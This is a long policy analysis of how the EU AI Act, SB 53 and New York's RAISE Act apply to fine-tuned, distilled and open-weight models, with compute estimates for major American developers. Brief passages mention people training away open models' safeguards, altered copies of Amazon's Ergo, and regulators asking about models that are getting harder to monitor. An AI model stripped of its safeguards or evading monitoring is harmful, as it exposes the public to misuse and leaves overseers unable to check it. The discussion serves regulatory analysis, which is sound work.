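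On the first reading, the compute used to train the original model counts toward the total of a company that modifies it. A frontier model is one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who did the training. The sentence about modifications expressly counts compute from the original training run, and "a preceding foundation model" isn't limited to the developer's own models.

On the second reading, only the modifier's own training counts. The best evidence is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which defines someone who has trained a frontier model as a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model hasn't used the computing power that went into the original. The New York State Senate's text has the same words.

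In case (a), on the first reading, the original model's 2 × 10^26 operations would count toward the modifier's total, bringing it to 2.05 × 10^26. The modifier would be a frontier developer, with the heavier duties if its revenue was above $500 million. On the second reading, only the modifier's own 5 × 10^24 operations count, which is a twentieth of the threshold, so it has no duties.

| Case | EU AI Act | State acts, inherited compute | State acts, own training only |
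|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 5 × 10^24 added to 2 × 10^26 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| (b) 8 × 10^24 added to 3 × 10^24 | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Not covered | Not covered |
| (c) 4 × 10^24 added to a systemic-risk model of unknown compute | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Depends on the original compute | Not covered |
| (c) with the original known to be 5 × 10^26 | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Not covered |

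The second reading seems better because it gives effect to the words "the person has used", which would add very little under the first. The sentence about later modifications still has a purpose under the second reading, because it stops a developer from splitting up the training of its own model to stay below 10^26.

The first reading also has no sensible lower limit, since a hobbyist who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a downloadable frontier model would become a frontier developer. The word "material" might exclude trivial changes, but it most naturally describes the "other" modifications, not fine-tuning. This result is hard to reconcile with the California legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

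California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the threshold would have started at 3 × 10^25 operations, and a state body would have set it from 2027. SB 53 has no such threshold, which suggests that lawmakers decided to leave out companies that fine-tune someone else's model. A supporter of the first reading could reply that the general sentence about modifications replaced the threshold.

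### What commentators say

Most commentators who address the point favour the second reading or assume it. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article published shortly before the California bill passed, relied on the words "has used, or intends to use" to conclude that a company fine-tuning someone else's model has no obligations. It predicted that large companies would routinely license and customise base models, and that California would then try to regulate them too. A reader asked in a comment why the original training run wouldn't count when the bill expressly includes it.

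In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine calls it "unrealistic" that fine-tuning would push a company that uses AI in its business over the threshold of 10^26 operations. That is true only if the compute used to train the original model doesn't count toward the company's total. For New York's amended act, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to ask whether their own training exceeds the threshold, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm says the act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but it doesn't discuss fine-tuning directly.

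Other advice is more cautious. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* tells companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative compute. This is closer to the first reading, though it may only be a prudent way for a company to check whether it is covered. Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, goes further and describes the act as targeting any company with more than $500 million in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". At least "deploys" is wrong, because a company that only deploys someone else's model hasn't trained anything and so isn't a frontier developer on either reading.

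The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both acts count fine-tuning towards the total but doesn't address whose computation counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. New York's oversight office could settle the question there by regulation. Until then, a large company that fine-tunes a frontier model takes some legal risk, though probably not much, by relying on the second reading.

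SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. *More on SB 53* also raised the concern that the original developer might have to publish this report after someone else modified its model. It proposed a sentence to rule this out, but lawmakers didn't add it. The final text requires the report when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, so the original developer shouldn't have to publish one if someone else releases that version.

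### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model. Users soon found references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

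If that is right, Cursor's own training took three times as much computation as the original model's, which is nine times the EU's threshold of one third. A modifier stays within that threshold only if the base model accounts for at least three quarters of the final total. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's figure slightly differently, as a quarter of the pretraining, but either version puts Cursor far above the threshold.

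Cursor modified the same Kimi model more heavily for its next version, Composer 2.5, released in May. Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute, according to *Model Drop* (2026), which is between five and six times the compute used for the original model. Cursor trained the model further on a large dataset of code and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.

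Cursor therefore looks like the provider of both models in the EU, if it offers them there. The models probably count as general-purpose even though they are made for coding, because the Commission counts code as text and a model built on a general one has probably kept many of its other abilities. Using another company's computers doesn't change Cursor's position, because a company that has a model developed for it and releases it under its own name is still the provider. Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot post reproduced by Willison (2026).

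It is less certain whether Composer 2 is a systemic-risk model. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, accounts for a quarter of its total training compute, so Composer 2 passes 10^25 operations if K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Moonshot has said that the earlier Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual approximation, and K2.5 added more training. Composer 2's total was probably at least 1.2 × 10^25, which is enough for the EU presumption. Cursor may have notified the Commission, but outsiders can't tell without a public list.

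Both state acts probably exclude Composer 2, whichever reading is right. Its total would reach 10^26 operations only if training Kimi K2.5 had taken at least 2.5 × 10^25, about eight times the estimate for Kimi K2. For Composer 2.5 to reach 10^26, training its base model would have to have taken at least 1.5 × 10^25.

Cursor hadn't announced that it was using Kimi, and this came out because outsiders went looking. Regulators can apply the one-third rule only if they know that a model was built on another model.

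### Distillation

A company can also benefit from another model without using its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Google, for instance, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

The one-third rule doesn't normally apply to distillation, because the student has its own weights and isn't a modified version of the teacher. If the student is a general-purpose model, the company that trains it is its provider under the ordinary rules. Some companies fine-tune one company's open-weight model on the outputs of another's. The comparison is then with the model whose weights they started from.

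In the EU, the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total, but the compute used to generate private training data does. A company that buys outputs from a closed model may not know how large the teacher is, so it has to estimate this compute. The estimate will rarely affect whether the company is covered. If a teacher with 10^12 active parameters generates 10^11 tokens, that takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the systemic-risk threshold.

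Under the state acts, the teacher's compute doesn't count toward a student model's total, even on the first reading, because the student's developer isn't modifying the teacher. So a company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune a frontier model might be a frontier developer, but a company that uses the same amount to train a student on that model's outputs is not.

New York's original RAISE Act, by contrast, had a second definition of a frontier model that didn't require the student to meet the 10^26 threshold. As reproduced in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), it covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

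The clause would have covered fewer companies than it seems to, because that version placed its duties on "large developers". A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a leading model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, so the duties would not have applied to it. A company like Google, already a large developer, would have had the full set of duties for a model distilled at the same cost.

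An early New York State Senate print of the bill also required the original developer to describe, in its safety protocol, how it tested whether others could modify the model, or use it to create another foundation model, in a way that would produce critical risk. The amended act's list of framework topics does not include such a test.

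## How open-weight releases are treated

Cursor could build its coding models on Kimi because Moonshot AI had published Kimi's weights for anyone to download. The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-weight models from some duties, but only if the licence is permissive enough and the model isn't a systemic-risk model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no exemption for open-weight models.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

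A developer can publish a model's weights and still restrict how people use them, or keep the training data secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, wants developers of open-source AI to disclose detailed information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included that information.

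The AI Act's exemption has strict licence requirements, but it doesn't require a provider to publish the training data. The provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission expects the information on use to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product.

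The licence must give everyone four rights:

- to obtain the model free of charge (the provider may verify users for safety reasons, but may not reject people because of their country of origin)
- to use it without paying
- to modify it
- to pass on the model or a modified version.

The provider may require users to credit it and to share their versions under the same or similar terms. It loses the exemption if the licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for companies with many users or for particular commercial uses.

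Restrictions meant to prevent harm are harder to judge. The Commission accepts terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on weapons work should pass, but many developers attach a much longer acceptable-use policy, and a provider can't be sure that every item meets this standard.

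The provider also can't make money from access to the model. It loses the exemption if it charges businesses while giving academics free access, requires users to buy support, or offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as charging, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. The provider may still sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version, if the free model is fully usable without them.

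### What the exemption removes

A provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build products on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative. The exemption probably helps small foreign developers most, since they can upload a model without first hiring someone in Europe.

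The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission sees no reason to drop these duties, because published weights reveal very little about the data used to train them. Fortune (2026) also notes that most open-weight providers don't fully reveal their training data.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption entirely. The Commission says the exemption exists because open models help research and innovation, and because publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to ensure. Neither reason justifies skipping a risk assessment. Anyone can inspect a published model, but that doesn't mean anyone has tested whether it can help build a biological weapon, or acted to reduce the risk if it can.

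A provider can therefore lose the exemption after release. If an American company publishes an open-source model trained with just under 10^25 operations, then trains it past that threshold and publishes the result, it must document training it finished long ago, appoint a representative and notify the Commission. A company that expects to keep training its model would be wise to keep records of the training from the start. It is less clear what the company should do about the first version, which people have already downloaded.

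### Downloads under the state acts

Gluck lists an exemption for universities in New York, but none for open weights in New York or California. Under both states' acts, offering a model for public download counts as deploying it, because anyone can then use, modify and copy it. A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must therefore have its transparency report online by the time the weights are available. The report must include any restrictions the licence places on the model's use.

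The exception for development and evaluation would cover sending the weights to a testing firm, but it would probably not cover offering them for public download, even if the developer called it a research release.

Some duties, such as incident reporting, are harder to meet once other people have copies of the model. A company that runs its own model can look for misuse in its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model may learn about an incident from the news. The reporting deadlines allow for late discovery. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that one has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so.

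It is also hard to decide which incidents count. Both acts count as an incident any unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. If the licence lets people modify the model freely, their changes are presumably authorised. But if it forbids removing the safeguards, a copy without them is arguably an unauthorised modification, and the developer may have to report any resulting deaths or injuries. A developer with a stricter licence could therefore have more to report, which lawmakers probably didn't intend.

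A large developer's framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights, a duty that serves no purpose for a model once its weights are public. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model. A sensible review of an open release would assume that some users will remove those safeguards, but neither act explicitly requires that assumption.

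Regulators can't undo an open-weight release. New York's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, and the European Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the EU market. Either measure could make the developer take down its download page, but copies on other sites and private computers would remain.

### Four American releases

The table shows how the rules apply to one model each from Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon. The compute figures are estimates based on the usual formulas and what the companies have published.

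| Model | Does the licence meet the EU test? | Training compute | EU open-source exemption | Frontier model in the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Yes | Probably 3 to 6 × 10^24 | Probably | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Probably | 1.8 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Probably not | Unknown, but probably above 10^25 | Very unlikely | Probably not |

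Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. The Commission specifically lists such user thresholds as disqualifying a model from the open-source exemption. Other developers' licences have them too, and IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) compares them. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That puts it well above the EU's training-compute threshold, so it couldn't have the exemption under any licence.

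The licence does matter for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Meta would be exempt from the EU AI Act's documentation requirements if it used a standard open-source licence, but its own licence doesn't qualify. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply. Its licence for the later Llama 4 models more clearly fails to qualify, because it withholds rights from companies based in the EU.

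OpenAI released two **gpt-oss** models in August 2025, three days too late for the extra time to comply that older models get. GeekWire pointed out that their licence, the standard open-source Apache 2.0, allows any cloud company to offer them. OpenAI said that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. That is about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their usual peak speed. The estimate would rise to 6 × 10^24 if training used less precise numbers, which let the chips run twice as fast.

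The exemption therefore probably applies. The main unknown is how much private training data OpenAI generated with its other models, because the EU also counts the computation used to generate it. The model is too far below 10^26 operations for this to matter in California or New York.

**Nemotron.** Nvidia's current and earlier terms for its open models, NVIDIA (2026) and NVIDIA (2025), both allow commercial use and distribution of modified versions. They seem to meet the EU's standard for a free and open-source licence, though this could depend on the detailed conditions and on which terms Nvidia attached to a given model. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in 2024 under a still earlier version of the terms. Training its 340 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is enough computation that Nvidia will owe the full set of duties, whatever the licence,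 once its transition period ends in August 2027.

Nvidia announced the newer Nemotron 3 Ultra with up to 50 billion active parameters. At that size, training would pass 10^25 floating-point operations after about 33 trillion tokens. Without Nvidia's figures for the number of tokens and the compute used in later training, it is unknown whether the model passed that threshold.

**Ergo.** Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and ranks it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. The licence lets companies use, modify and sell the model. But a company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). This looks like the separate commercial licence that the Commission says disqualifies a model. Because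 the limit applies to all of a hosting company's revenue, the company could need Amazon's permission even if it earned almost nothing from Ergo.

Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, Bedrock. That alone wouldn't remove the exemption, because customers can download the weights for free instead.

Amazon doesn't appear to have published Ergo's training compute. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, so it would pass the EU threshold after about 30 trillion training tokens. It may well have done so, especially since Amazon built it for long programming tasks, and developers usually train such models with a lot of reinforcement learning. Amazon would have needed about 200 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to get from there to the state threshold, counting the compute used both to generate attempts and to train on them.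 That seems unlikely, but outsiders can't rule it out.

If Ergo is above the EU threshold, Amazon could argue that Ergo isn't among the most advanced models. Amazon's own results are mixed. On software tasks from Amazon's businesses, Ergo scored 65.4, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it was slightly ahead of both on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark.

### Should open models have lighter rules?

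Supporters of lighter rules point out that outsiders can repeat the developer's safety tests on an open model, look inside it, and keep studying the same version for years, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. This is a real benefit, but it comes after release. If researchers then find a serious problem, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it.

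Open models also increase competition. Mozilla reports that the best open model of September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. Other companies can also run an open model, which helps when its developer is short of chips. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot couldn't. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", though OpenAI competes with those models.

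The competition argument for exempting open-weight models is strongest for small developers and small models. Mozilla's examples include a model that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a farmer's phone. A model that small is far below every threshold, so none of the heavy duties apply to it. Those duties add little to the cost of a frontier model, so its developer hardly needs an exemption to compete.

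People who want stricter rules worry most that anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's safeguards. Amazon's licence for Ergo forbids this, yet KIberblick found altered copies on Hugging Face the day after the model's release. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* (2026) calls the ban more a statement of intent than a control, because Amazon can't see what people do with the model on their own servers.

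Defenders of open releases can reply that open models aren't the most capable ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Ergo 177 days behind. Companies and governments therefore have some months to see what a given level of ability can do before anyone can download it. This is a fair point, but three months is not long to fix vulnerable software in hospitals and power plants. The closed models also had safeguards and monitoring during those months, so their record may not show what people would do with a copy that has neither.

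A developer might make a similar argument under the state acts. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in much the same form from another public source, so the developer could say that its new model adds no such risk because an older open model already gives the same answers. Each release would then be easier to justify than the last, although the exclusion covers only information, not what a model does on its own.

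A more useful rule would require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before they publish the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. The early New York bill would have required something similar, but the final act doesn't. In the EU, the general duty to assess systemic risks probably requires such a test for open models with systemic risk, since removing the safeguards is one of the first things people do with them.

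## Which American companies and models each law reaches

All three laws very probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), and probably Meta. Nvidia has a model that only the EU AI Act covers, and Microsoft and Amazon probably do too. A few well-funded laboratories with few sales could be in the states' lower tier, but there is no public proof that any of them is.

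This section relies on outside estimates of training compute and on what the companies have done, because no official list is available. The European Commission hasn't published its list of systemic-risk models, and SB 53 doesn't create a register of developers.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It thinks another 22 fall below that figure but can't rule out that they reach it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for December 2026.

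American companies trained 26 of the 33 models. OpenAI trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI and Inflection AI, a smaller company, trained two each, and Nvidia trained one. The other seven come from developers in China, France and Saudi Arabia.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 operations) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the California and New York threshold of 10^26. Eight others have no estimate, so some of them may also exceed the threshold. Epoch AI reports in a summary of its findings that the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

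There are probably many more by now. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from about 10 to about 80. "Notable" models are state of the art, highly cited or historically important. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count since that forecast.

Epoch's list also differs from what the laws cover:

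- It leaves out models that a company has never disclosed, while the state acts apply as soon as a developer begins training.
- It counts OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o. If OpenAI built them from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat all three as one model.
- It includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. These meet the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but they may be too narrow to be foundation models under the state acts.
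- Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its main figure can be lower than the total that the laws ask for.

### How good the estimates are

When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI uses the same architecture-based and hardware-based methods as the Commission. It prefers the architecture-based method, according to *Estimation*, its guide to its methods. A hardware-based estimate usually has to assume how fast the chips ran, typically 30% to 50% of their peak speed for large training runs.

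The developers of most leading closed models haven't published enough for either method, so Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and then estimates the unknown model's compute from its score. It takes the median of these estimates. Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, which do a lot of extra computation when they answer a question.

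Epoch tested the method by hiding the true figures of models it already knew about. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, and the 90% range went from 1.1 to 5. One of the test models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on it would have wrongly put that model above the EU threshold.

Epoch also labels its entries by confidence. In nine cases out of ten, the most confident estimates should be within a factor of three of the true value, and the most speculative within a factor of about 30.

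Grok-3's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations is one of the firmer ones, and the model would still exceed the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws if that estimate were three times too high. Claude Opus 4 may fall below that threshold, because Epoch's range for it runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 if its estimate were 2.2 times too high, but Claude 3 Opus, at 1.6 × 10^25, would not.

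The evidence about which developers cross the EU threshold of 10^25 is much better than the evidence for the state threshold of 10^26. Most of the big developers have several models with estimates above 10^25, and all of those estimates would have to be too high for a developer to fall below the threshold. At 10^26, a company's status can depend on a guess about one model.

### The leading models of 2026

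Until the autumn of 2025, most of the best models fell between the two thresholds. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, and three times that is 6.3 × 10^25, still below the higher threshold. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that SB 53's thresholds captured just three models at the time of writing.

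GPT-5 may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute for it than for GPT-4.5 because the company had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better results for the money. GPT-4.5 isn't certain to have been above the threshold either. Epoch's estimate from benchmarks is 6.4 × 10^25, but if that is too low by an average error, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch also guesses that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, even $200 million would have paid for 2 × 10^26 operations.

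The flagship models of late 2026 are much less likely to be below 10^26. The companies don't publish the figures, and Anthropic didn't disclose the number of parameters in Claude Opus 5, according to the newsletter issue *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. But outsiders know roughly how many chips the companies have.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes one such calculation for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model with the code name Spud. It assumes 200,000 H100 chips, each performing 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, for three months at 40% of their peak speed:

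200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7,900,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

That is thirteen times the state threshold. The inputs are guesses, but they could be wrong by a lot and the total would still exceed the threshold. For example, if the companies trained at the higher precision that was usual until recently, the chips would run at half the speed and the total would still be over 6 × 10^26.

The size of the newest data centres supports the same conclusion. Epoch estimates that a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the whole site would perform 10^26 operations in about four days, and a tenth of it would take six weeks.

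Under the EU AI Act, any general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities, so the leading models can be classified without a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped its index of capabilities in November 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could seriously argue that its model is behind the leaders.

### What the companies' conduct suggests

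Companies know their own compute, so what they publish and sign is also evidence, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to have a published framework since 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework two weeks before that date, saying it would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. Publishing the framework is close to an admission that Anthropic is a large frontier developer, since a company below either threshold would have no reason to write one for SB 53.

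The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The index doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, so it doesn't show whether they did the same.

A framework alone doesn't prove that a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed those of twelve developers before SB 53 took effect. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all published one by then. A framework counts as evidence only if the company wrote or changed it to comply with the law, and only Anthropic has explicitly said it did.

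Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. This is weak evidence that they have systemic-risk models, because many small companies signed it too, and so did IBM, whose published models appear to be well below 10^25 FLOP. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is stronger evidence, because a company that thought it had no systemic-risk models would have picked one of the other two chapters instead.

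Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and Nvidia wasn't on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Signing doesn't affect whether the AI Act covers a company. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show another way of meeting them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the duties that apply only to them, so the AI Office must have its own working list of those providers. It hasn't published the full list of recipients.

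The public does know that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Rapporteur report that the Commission has since asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

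Those questions fit the duties on systemic-risk models, so the Commission presumably places both companies in that class. The lack of any reported similar letter to Google, Meta or SpaceX does not show that they are outside it. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

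### The developers compared

The table applies the three tests to eleven American developers. Where a company hasn't disclosed anything about its newest model, the entry uses an older model for which there is better evidence. "Large" and "lower" are the two tiers of frontier developer in the state acts.

| Developer | Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE from January 2027 | Evidence |
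|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed, very probably above 10^26 | Systemic-risk | Large | Large | Strong for the EU, good for the states |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed, very probably above 10^26 | Systemic-risk | Large | Large | Strong |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Undisclosed, very probably above 10^26 | Systemic-risk | Large | Large | Strong for the EU, good for the states |
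| SpaceX's AI division | Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk | Large | Large | Strong |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25, newer models undisclosed | Systemic-risk | Probably large | Probably large | Strong for the EU, fair for the states |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Strong for the EU, fair for the states |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview | Probably between 10^25 and 10^26 | Probably systemic-risk | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Weak |
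| Amazon | Ergo | Probably between 10^25 and 10^26 | Probably systemic-risk | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Weak |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | Unknown | Not covered | Lower, if above 10^26 | Probably not covered | Very weak |
| Thinking Machines | None with a public estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Lower, if above 10^26 | Lower, if above 10^26 | Very weak |
| Reflection AI | None with a public estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Lower, if above 10^26 | Lower, if above 10^26 | Very weak |

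The first eight companies, with their affiliates, each take in far more than $500 million a year, so their tier depends only on whether they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

### Companies that all three laws reach

SpaceX's AI division most clearly exceeds the state compute threshold, with two models estimated at more than four times that level. The revenue test also counts SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites, so the result doesn't depend on how much Grok earns. The company's position in the EU is more favourable than the table suggests. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so if it offered them in the EU straight away, it has until August 2027 to comply for both. That extension wouldn't cover a model from a newer pre-training run.

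Anthropic's own compliance framework removes most of the doubt that the estimates leave about the company. OpenAI and Google haven't made equally explicit statements that are easy to point to. Outsiders probably know least about Google's training compute, as Epoch gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro and includes them because of their benchmark results and Google's resources. But OpenAI and Google both compete with Anthropic at the top of the field and have the chips to do so. It isn't plausible that either has stayed below 10^26 through all of 2026.

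American export controls can delay a model's arrival on the EU market, and the EU duties for that model may then start later. The US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its release by Anthropic in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such an order does not change Anthropic's status in California or New York, which depends on having trained the model.

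Meta's coverage is the least certain of the group. It is clear under the EU AI Act, because the compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is based on parameter and token counts that Meta published. It is less clear under the state laws, because the largest Meta model on Epoch's list, Llama 4 Behemoth, has a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the states' threshold.

The evidence for including Meta is indirect. Epoch tracks Meta and the other four companies in this group as the five leading American developers by compute use. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, but it expanded its safety framework as the deadlines approached, and SB 53 is an obvious reason for a California company to do so. If Meta has never started a training run above 10^26 operations, only the EU's heavy duties apply to it.

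### Companies that only the EU reaches

Nvidia is best known for its chips, but it also trains models. The training compute of Nemotron-4 340B is well above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the state threshold. The only uncertainty is the total compute of its later models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia may therefore have no duties under either state act, even though it is one of the richest companies in the world and sells the chips on which nearly everyone else trains.

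Microsoft has published little about the size of its own models, but it said it trained MAI-1-preview, a language model from August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. Large training runs usually take between one and four months, so the model is most likely between the thresholds. More than a year has passed since then, so Microsoft may have trained a larger model.

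Amazon's position is similar. Ergo was probably trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but Amazon hasn't published the training compute of its closed models.

Microsoft and Amazon both sell other developers' models through their cloud services, but that doesn't make Microsoft the provider of GPT-6.2 or Amazon the provider of Claude. Neither these sales nor the number of chips the two companies own shows whether the laws cover them as model developers. According to Epoch, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their customers use much of it, and Oracle isn't a leading model developer.

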